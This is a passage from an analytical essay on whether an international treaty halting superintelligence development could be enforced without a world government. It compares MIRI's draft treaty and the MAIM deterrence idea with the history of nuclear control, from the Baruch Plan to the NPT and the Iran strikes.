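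The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the halt can work without universal membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access to them. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. It depends on the companies that design and print the processors, and on only three significant makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. SK Hynix and Samsung are Korean, and Micron is American. If China, the United States and their close allies joined, an outside country would find it almost impossible to make modern AI chips, and its existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. It also couldn't secretly train on rented coalition chips, because inspectors would monitor their use.

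Members of the coalition could use its supervised computers, and poorer members would get technical help and money toward monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out could lose their chip supply and the export markets for their AI services. The research ban would apply to people abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue banned work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for anyone else to hire.

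The team concedes to the critics that a few experts who moved abroad could make a large difference to a small programme. It also concedes that a member could secretly use a non-member's territory for research it had banned at home. If a non-member tried a sudden dash to superintelligence, members who weren't sure they could stop it might abandon the treaty and join the race. Over many years, better algorithms could cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. The team therefore still wants at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has, and it accepts that a halt with gaps can't eliminate the risk.

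Some sceptics think a treaty is the wrong kind of tool. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book compared their proposal to asking the homeowners' association for a strongly worded resolution when drug cartels are about to fight a war outside your house. The critic argued that if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the remedy has to be equally drastic, such as a world government that bans AI, or a worldwide hunt for everyone who knows how to build it, backed by a willingness to fight a nuclear war with China if necessary. The critic called a world government nearly impossible and doubted that either plan would succeed, but thought success was at least possible.

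A reader replied that the minimum was much smaller. A few major powers would have to agree to bomb any data centre they couldn't monitor. Reaching that agreement would be hard, but far easier than founding a world government.

The critic has a point about the great powers, because no treaty can force them to keep a halt they no longer want. But unless one of them conquered the rest, they would also have to agree to create a world government, and governments that wouldn't accept a ban on superintelligence are unlikely to hand their armies to a body that would impose one. Creating it would take even more agreement between Washington and Beijing than the treaty does. A world government would have an advantage only if it already existed when one of them changed its mind.

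### How reliable a halt has to be

A possible change of mind matters more the longer the halt has to last. If each year there is a chance p that somebody breaks the halt and nobody stops them in time, the chance that the halt survives for T years is (1 − p)ᵀ.

| Yearly chance of an unstopped breach | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% | 20% |
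| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 92% |

A system that fails once in fifty years on average would probably last twenty years, but probably not fifty. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, a system needs an annual probability of failure, p, of about 0.1 per cent, or an average of one failure in a thousand years.

Supporters of a halt want it to last a long time. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for one that lasts decades. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years, roughly the time since the invention of the atomic bomb, might well be enough.

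The formula assumes that p is constant and that each year is independent of the others, and both assumptions are probably wrong. Better algorithms would make a breach easier every year. If p started at 0.5 per cent and doubled every ten years, the halt would have an 86 per cent chance of lasting twenty years but a 20 per cent chance of lasting fifty. But inspectors might also get better at their work, and governments might get used to the ban.

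Uncertainty about p, the yearly chance that the halt fails, makes the long-term outlook better than the average value of p suggests. Suppose there is an even chance that p is zero, because every government is sincerely afraid of superintelligence, and an even chance that it is 4 per cent. The average is 2 per cent, but the halt has about a 56 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 36 per cent if p were known to be 2 per cent. If the halt had survived for thirty years, that would also be some evidence that p is zero.

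Nobody has measured p, but it is the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt gets past the enforcers. If there is one serious attempt every five years and the enforcers stop nine out of ten, p is 2 per cent. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, they would have to stop 199 out of 200.

An authority with that record couldn't allow vetoes or wait for a suspect's permission to inspect. It would need inspectors who could enter any building in any country and forces that could act within days. It also couldn't let any government be strong enough to resist it, because that government might make the next attempt. These are the first two marks of a singleton, a single highest decision-maker that is secure against all challengers. The longer the halt has to last and the more reliable it has to be, the harder it is to do without them. A single failure might end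 a ban on superintelligence, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived the arrival of several new nuclear powers.

Making attempts rarer works just as well as stopping more of them. If somebody tries only once in fifty years, enforcers who stop 19 attempts out of 20 also keep p at 0.1 per cent. That success rate is still demanding, but it is easier to imagine achieving it without a world ruler. A halt that most governments want can therefore work with weaker enforcement, so persuasion and enforcement can partly replace each other.

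A singleton would also add a danger of its own, so the need for a reliable halt justifies one only if the singleton is itself extremely reliable. Suppose it cut the yearly chance of a breach by anyone else to 0.1 per cent, but had a 1 per cent chance each year of deciding to build superintelligence itself or falling into the hands of people who would. The halt would then have about a 58 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, slightly lower than under a treaty with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year.

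### Deterrence without a treaty

Great powers might also restrain one another without a central body. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

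Under MAIM, a state racing towards superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, the rivals would be at that state's mercy, and if the state lost control of its AI, everyone might die. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in this situation, whether or not they know it.

The rivals would start with espionage. They could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by bribing or blackmailing insiders or hacking the training process so that the finished AI performed badly. Next, they would move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants and, if those failed, missile strikes on data centres. In the worst case, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

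A state could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building it would take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could attack during the years of construction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium as "toothless". Armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger it, and without verification or the threat of force, each side would assume that the other was continuing in secret. This objection has less force against MIRI's draft because it has inspectors and Article XII. MAIM is much like Article XII without the rest of the treaty. Each government decides for itself which projects it can't tolerate, with no agreed limit and no review afterwards.

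MAIM is therefore about as far from a singleton as enforcement can get. It has no highest decision-maker, and it is designed so that nobody is secure against challengers. It would also give other capable states a role if the United States and China decided to build together, since Russia, for example, could try to sabotage them both. It is much less clear whether such a loose system would hold.

Escalation is the most obvious danger. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI projects might become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could develop better cyberweapons, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to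 limit their missile defences. An agreement not to fortify data centres would itself be a modest arms control treaty, and somebody would have to check that both sides kept it.

States also don't know what their rivals would tolerate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, or whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets in a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the great powers to spell out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to let inspectors in, because a state that could show that its data centre was used only to answer customers' questions would have less to fear.

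The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear peace depends on the ability to hit back after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize has to be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. The threshold is V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from nuclear war if it doesn't, and I is a loss that the attacker suffers either way. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 50 per cent, the prize has to be worth more than 102. If the enemy hides its missiles better and π falls to 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth more than 910.

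According to the paper, the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, because a country that built an AGI and kept control of it would dominate its rival completely. MAIM therefore relies on the threat of sabotage before the AGI is built. But the rival then has to know how close the project is to success. If it waits too long, it loses its only chance to stop the project, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over a harmless data centre.

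It is hard to judge from outside how capable a country's AI is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. Each might then go to war expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks make such misjudgments more likely, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems. Even unfounded fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

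The treaty would reduce these dangers, since each side would learn far more from registers and inspectors than from its spies, and with a fixed limit, everyone would know in advance what counts as a violation. The treaty would still depend on deterrence, because nothing else would restrain a superpower that had decided to cheat.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't intend their standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want the benefits of more capable AI to accept more transparency and verification over time. If the standoff had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting the five years that governments might need to negotiate something better, but only a 20 per cent chance of lasting the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

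## What nuclear control shows

Governments have faced a similar choice before with nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would run all dangerous atomic work, with no veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused. Two decades later, states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which governments keep their nuclear plants and an international agency inspects them. The 1946 plan was much closer to a singleton, but only the results of the NPT, in force since 1970, are known.

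### Why the experts of 1946 gave up on inspection

The first plan began with five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw the work.

The consultants first looked for a workable inspection system, and concluded unanimously that none would work as long as nations ran their own atomic plants. Most of the steps toward a power station are also steps toward a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. They would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because nobody can look for a device whose principle they have never heard of. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as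 well as instruments and keep track of scientists and probably students. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would want such a job, and thought that suspicion of a rival would itself push countries into secret work.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the most dangerous plants, and do its own research on explosives so that it would always know more than any government. Countries could still run small research reactors, and later power stations, on fuel leased from the Authority.

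This would make cheating easier to spot. Any national uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its purpose, so an inspector would only have to find the mine. Barnard and colleagues admitted that some risk would remain, but they thought a whole bomb programme, from mine to weapon, would be too big to hide.

MIRI's draft treaty has part of this advantage, because it bans most large training runs whatever their purpose. But it lets owners keep chips that can do both legal and illegal work, and the consultants gave up on inspection because of that kind of overlap. By their reasoning, the Coalition Technical Body should own the chips.

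### How near the Baruch Plan came to a singleton

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties, which he said in the speech introducing *The Baruch Plan* (1946) should be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto such penalties, and he wanted to remove that veto for atomic offences only. He estimated that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate.

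On paper, the Authority came fairly close to the first mark of a singleton, a single highest decision-maker, though only for atomic energy. It alone could research atomic explosives, and national atomic agencies would be subordinate to it where its work required. But Baruch didn't give it an army, so governments would have had to carry out any serious punishment. Several prominent Americans, including the commerce secretary Henry Wallace, thought this made the quarrel over the veto pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the voting rules were. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study of the period for lessons about AI, also judges the veto strategically irrelevant.

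The Authority would clearly have lacked the second mark, security against all challengers. The consultants wanted its plants spread among countries so that if the system collapsed and each government took over the plants on its own soil, none would gain a large advantage. They would hardly have planned for this if they had thought no one could challenge the Authority.

The Authority would have met the third mark, control over major features of social life, only if atomic energy had become as important as many people then expected. It would have sold electricity from its own reactors inside national economies. Baruch wanted it to interfere as little as possible with everything else.

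The fourth mark is the ability to solve global coordination problems, and the plan would have dealt with one of them, the nuclear arms race. Baruch proposed a limited authority, but he hoped its success would lead to control of biological weapons and gas, and perhaps of war itself.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws. The Security Council veto would remain. In July he added that the Council could also impose sanctions, but that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. His plan was as lopsided as Baruch's, since only the United States had bombs to destroy.

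Moscow's most concrete objection was to the order of the steps in Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union would first have to let outsiders survey its uranium, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Wallace compared this to asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, the state of their research and the size of their uranium deposits, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have stopped halfway, having learned a great deal and given up little.

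Inspectors might also have identified targets for an American air attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

The Soviets also expected to lose every vote, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought any international authority would probably be American in practice. In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and aimed at a monopoly for one country (UN Security Council, *Official Records*, 1947). A country that expects to be outvoted can see an authority in which it has no veto as foreign rule.

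A fairer plan would probably have failed too. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in August 1945 Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

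The Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* dispatch reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

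Some Americans wanted to impose the Baruch Plan by force. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe's short list of events that might have led to international control includes a successful preventive strike, Stalin dying in 1945, and equal military strength on both sides.

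This history supports the critics' suspicion that only a war could create a central authority over great powers. It also suggests why a halt would have to be looser than the Baruch Plan. MIRI's draft lets the United States and China each veto a ruling against itself, much as Gromyko wanted, but also includes the intrusive inspection that Baruch wanted. Nobody offered Stalin that combination in 1946, although he would probably have refused the inspectors.

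### Inspection without ownership

International control returned in a much weaker form. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert material to weapons. The NPT followed. Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025) described its basic bargain: the states that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the others gave up the chance to build them in return for access to nuclear power. The five states allowed to keep their weapons are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

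The NPT relies on almost exactly the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had ruled out. Governments and companies own the plants. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors count it, seal it, film it and take samples. If a country breaks its obligations, the IAEA's 35-state board can report it to the Security Council, where each of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers has a veto. Governments then decide on any sanctions or military action.

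| | Baruch Plan | NPT and IAEA | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous facilities | The Authority | Governments and companies | Governments and companies |
| Who may keep the dangerous technology | Nobody, after the last stage | Five states | Nobody |
| Who can veto a finding or punishment | Nobody | Five states can veto UN sanctions | The United States and China can veto rulings |
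| Who uses force | Governments | Governments | Governments |
| What happened | Failed in 1946–47 | In force since 1970 | A proposal |

The IAEA meets none of the first three marks of a singleton. It isn't supreme, it can't defend itself, and it controls very little of social life. It has still helped contain one global problem.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. About 190 states belong to the treaty. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. The nuclear powers together have roughly 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s.

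These numbers aren't due to the treaty alone. Many countries never wanted a bomb, couldn't afford one, or relied on American protection. Nobody knows how many nuclear states there would be without the treaty.

### North Korea, Iraq and Iran

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006 and had carried out six tests by September 2017. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but nobody attacked the country to take its weapons away.

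Outsiders first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and later overestimated it. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then expanded a secret programme. IAEA inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared and missed most of the programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi weapon or made Saddam Hussein try harder. By 2003 UN inspectors had long since dismantled the programme, but the United States and Britain invaded without clear authorisation from the Council, claiming that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Searchers afterwards found no active nuclear programme.

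Iran remained in the treaty while enriching uranium far beyond what power stations normally need. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Without authorisation from the Security Council, Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft and missiles struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

Estimates of the damage differed widely. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was probably closer to two years. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks wrecked machinery but left inspectors knowing less than before, because Iran then restricted inspections. In November 2025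 the IAEA still couldn't verify what had happened to the uranium.

*If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. The strike shows that a government will use limited force to keep another from getting a dangerous technology, but it is much weaker evidence that force solves the problem. A strike on an AI data centre could have a similar result, destroying the chips while copies of the model survived elsewhere.

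### What each side can claim

Defenders of a halt can argue that the world has restrained its most dangerous weapon for decades without a world government. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and most countries that could build one haven't. Inspectors have worked in national plants for more than half a century, although the experts of 1946 considered inspection hopeless without international ownership. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan and AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

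Critics can point out that the system failed to stop some countries from getting nuclear weapons. It also gave five countries a permanent advantage, and they can use their Security Council vetoes to protect themselves and their friends. Governments repeatedly used force without the Council's approval, including against Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but did not use it to disarm North Korea, which had them. An AI halt enforced in the same way might not create a singleton, but powerful countries could still decide on their own to bomb weaker ones.

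Both descriptions are accurate, but defenders want to show that restraint doesn't require a supreme authority, while critics want to know whether the same degree of restraint would be enough for AI. That depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

### How many failures the world can survive

The NPT's record would be alarming if one failure were fatal. By most accounts, four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it took effect in 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is one every 14 years, or about a 7 per cent chance each year. A halt that failed at that rate would have only a 2 or 3 per cent chance of lasting fifty years.

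This comparison is a little unfair, because India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and South Africa joined only after giving up its bombs. North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty and built a weapon. At a rate of one such failure in 56 years, the chance of going fifty years without one is about 40 per cent, though a single case is a poor basis for an estimate.

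Defenders of a halt could object that the event comparable to a lethal superintelligence is nuclear war, which hasn't happened, rather than another state getting the bomb. But a state can choose not to use its bomb, while defenders of a halt believe that whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it. If they are right, a ban has to stop anyone from building one, and the nuclear system has several times failed to stop states from building bombs. If people can control a superintelligence, the nuclear record is more encouraging, but the case for a halt is also weaker.

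Governments that feared superintelligence would have less reason to cheat than North Korea had, but fear isn't always enough to stop them. In 1946, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Truman still kept the bomb and Stalin still pursued it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI may not provide such a visible example of danger before governments try to control it.

### How easy it is to see

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, notes that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Enriched uranium is hard to make, and inspectors can detect traces of it on a cloth wiped over a machine. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away.

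AI chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, and their narrow supply chain makes new ones fairly easy to track. But copying an algorithm or a finished model leaves no physical trace for inspectors to find. Zaidi and Dafoe think that nuclear developments are easier to verify than AI developments overall, and that governments can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry.

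Secret nuclear work has still escaped detection. The first Soviet test surprised most American intelligence officials, and Iraq hid a large programme from inspectors who were already in the country. Technical progress has also made detection harder. The uranium plants of the 1940s were enormous, while a modern centrifuge plant can fit inside a mountain, as Iran's does at Fordow. In 1946 Baruch expected discoveries to shift the line between safe and dangerous work, and he wanted the Authority to keep revising it. Algorithms improve much faster than centrifuges have, so a halt to AI would face a worse version of this problem.

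### How many could do it

Nuclear technology belonged to governments in its early decades. Private companies lead AI development, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the barriers to entry are lower for AI. AI also has far more commercial uses, so a halt would have to overcome opposition from a large industry as well as from generals.

For now, though, only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, and most are in the United States or China. Either government could order its own companies to stop, which is much easier than making another state give up a weapon. Having so few capable actors therefore makes a halt easier today than the contrast between governments and companies suggests. That would change if cheaper training let dozens of smaller groups catch up.

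The great powers would also be harder to satisfy under an AI halt than under nuclear control. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The NPT also let the strongest states keep their nuclear weapons, which is one reason they supported it. Under a halt, the two leading AI powers would have to stop first and accept inspections of their own facilities as well as everyone else's.

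### What no precedent covers

Scher wants people to conclude from these examples only that similar things "have been done before to some extent". He rejects the idea that a halt would be normal or that governments already know how to do it. He is speaking for himself about an earlier draft, but his caution applies equally to the November text.

Each precedent covers a different part of the plan. The NPT and the IAEA show that an international body can inspect sensitive plants in dozens of countries. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow show that rival superpowers can check each other's weapons without a third party in charge. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals shows that governments can phase out a profitable product, though the market for those chemicals was tiny compared with the AI industry. Scher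 has no comparable example for verifying a ban on research and calls this verification one of the plan's weak points.

The closest precedent for a complete ban on a technology is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids all members, including the great powers, from developing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees, until the early 1990s.

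## Whether consent and law make a difference in kind

Governments choose to join treaties, even if some later cheat, as the Soviet Union did. Defenders of a halt think this choice separates their plan from a pivotal act, such as a small team melting the world's chips without anyone's permission. Critics answer that the halt would also bind states that never agreed to it, and that an authority can be dangerous even if governments founded it lawfully.

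### Force that people can see coming

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky accepts that his proposal rests on force. He thinks all law does, since someone who refuses to pay taxes, refuses the fine and then tries to escape from jail may be shot. But in a well-run state, only a few official bodies may use force, and people can stay safe by learning the rules and following them, an assurance that bandits don't offer. He admits that laws can be terribly unjust, and mentions a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest. He still thinks it matters to the peasant that obeying keeps the soldiers away.

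Suppose an Icelandic company owns 1,000 AI chips and rents them to hospitals. If somebody burned all GPUs, the company would lose everything without warning and could have done nothing to prevent it. Under the draft treaty, it could read the rules, declare its chips and carry on with its business. It would lose some freedom, but nobody would have a reason to attack it, so for this company the treaty differs in kind from burning all GPUs.

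Yudkowsky also wants the rules to be public because misunderstandings start wars. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took polite British warnings for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein similarly misjudged the response to his invasion of Kuwait. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, Yudkowsky would have diplomats say plainly that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. But after his 2023 article, he wrote that threatening sanctions or war is morally not very different from acting on the threat, even if one never has to act.

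He rejects private violence partly because it wouldn't work. If the head of an AI lab had a change of heart, the company would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had wanted. Closing 5 per cent of AI research would only delay the end slightly. Only force that works reliably everywhere could help, and he thinks it has to come from states. This is a good argument against a lone attacker but not against a pivotal act, which by definition would work everywhere. The objection to a pivotal act has to be that nobody could foresee it or have any say in it.

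For Yudkowsky, who gets a say depends on who could be hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would mostly leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments have to settle the matter by treaty. By this reasoning, a country has no more right to build a superintelligence privately than a factory has to poison a river that flows into the next country.

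The draft treaty partly supports this case because it includes safeguards that a secret team with a powerful AI would not offer. Its limits are public, two rival governments have to agree on any change, and an attack must be proportionate and be reviewed afterwards.

But the draft is less like the law of a well-run state than the comparison suggests. In such a state, the police bring their evidence to a court, whereas under Article XII each member judges the evidence itself. If a hundred countries joined, all their governments would be allowed to use force, although few could strike far from home. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban to be "uniform and universal", yet the United States and China could each veto a ruling against itself.

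Governments could fix these faults by giving one body the sole right to use force, and enough force to act against the United States and China. The halt would then be more predictable and would treat everyone alike, but that body would be the single highest decision-maker, which is the first mark of a singleton. Domestic law is reliable largely because a state has authority over everyone it governs. Requiring an independent court's approval for every attack would be safer, since the court could prevent attacks but not order them. But approval would take time, and there might be little of it if a government were racing to finish a training run.

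### Countries that never agreed

Yudkowsky's 2023 article called for destroying a rogue data centre even in a country outside the agreement. On the EA Forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter objected that attacking countries whether or not they have signed a treaty is not a way of enforcing it. Another comment discussed Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor, which Yudkowsky had offered as a precedent. The commenter thought Israel had made the right decision, but pointed out that the attack was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. They knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-member unless it attacks a member first.

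Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike states outside it. But he thought a coalition of nuclear powers could still decide to do it.

MIRI's draft takes the same position. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so in effect it sets a rule for non-members too. Non-members would also be open to attack under Article XII, which MIRI applies to "any actor—party or non-party" that credibly moves towards superintelligence. This departs from the usual rule in international law, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to them. A country outside the coalition would also have no right to complain under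 Article XI, which is open only to members, even if one of its own buildings were wrongly bombed.

Defenders of the agreement can answer that self-defence doesn't require the other side's consent. Abecassis, one of its drafters, describes it as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. The draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises the right of self-defence, and adds that AI's speed may make pre-emptive action necessary.

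This stretches the law. Article 51 refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and even lawyers who read it more broadly usually require an attack to be imminent. A training run is not an armed attack, and it might be months or years away from producing anything dangerous. If the coalition could strike on these grounds, other governments could claim the same right against a neighbour's reactor or virus laboratory.

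The UN Security Council could provide a firmer legal basis for a strike. Nearly every country, including North Korea, belongs to the UN and so has consented in advance, at least in a general way, to the Council's power to authorise force against threats to peace. But Russia, Britain and France could then veto a strike, as could the United States and China, and the draft lets members bypass the UN in an emergency.

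The moral case for coercing outsiders is stronger than the legal one. A government that builds a superintelligence endangers eight billion people without their consent, and respecting its refusal to join allows it to do so. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the danger. A project with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone causes 800 million deaths on average, and preventing it could justify a strike that kills hundreds of people. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the average is 80 deaths, and the same strike would do more harm than it prevents. Under the draft, the attackers would estimate this chance themselves, and the country they attacked would have no part in the decision.

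Pressure also affects the consent of countries that do join. Many would sign because they would otherwise lose access to AI chips and to American and Chinese markets. International law accepts agreements made under economic pressure, but not those made under an unlawful threat of force. The draft mostly meets this standard, because it threatens force against countries that build superintelligence, not against those that merely refuse to sign.

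### Whose consent counts

A participant in one online discussion thought the great powers could accept enforcement by airstrike because they wouldn't be bombed themselves. They would be patient with one another and strict with everyone else, much as nuclear-armed states are under the NPT. Another participant replied that the halt would be harsher than the NPT, because Israel, India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the treaty and nobody attacked them for it.

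The superpowers' privileges most weaken the claim that a halt would rest on agreed rules. Defenders can reply that the United States and China would also give up the most, since they have the largest AI projects and would have to admit each other's inspectors. The privileges also aren't essential to a halt. MIRI offers its text only as an example of an agreement, and the earlier version from If Anyone Builds It gave every member a vote in a yearly conference. Governments that wanted broader consent could return to something like it, if the two superpowers were willing to be outvoted.

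Taiwan is an especially hard case. Its factories make most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing regards it as part of China and it has no seat at the UN. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without joining and accept inspections. It already does this for nuclear material, through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. About 23 million people would then live under foreign rules for their most important industry, and Beijing would be one of two governments that could veto any change in those rules. The United States might protect Taiwan's interests, but Taiwan itself would have no vote.

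Even a member's signature shows only that its government agreed. Chinese citizens couldn't vote out leaders who signed a bad treaty. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve a formal treaty, but people who were children at the time might live under it for decades. Arms control agreements in general have this limitation, and few people think nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union were illegitimate because Soviet citizens had no free elections.

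Defenders can also point out that the public never agreed to the race. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories want public consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but they don't ask for the same consent before governments ban it. That is reasonable if a mistaken ban can be undone but a mistaken decision to build superintelligence can't. Some critics object that a ban could become permanent.

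### The fear of permanent tyranny

The AI researcher Nora Belrose makes this objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thinks governments are unlikely ever to establish a global pause that achieves its supporters' goals. If they did, she argues, the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. The two objections are consistent because they apply to different halts, a weak one that would fail and a strong one that would be dangerous.

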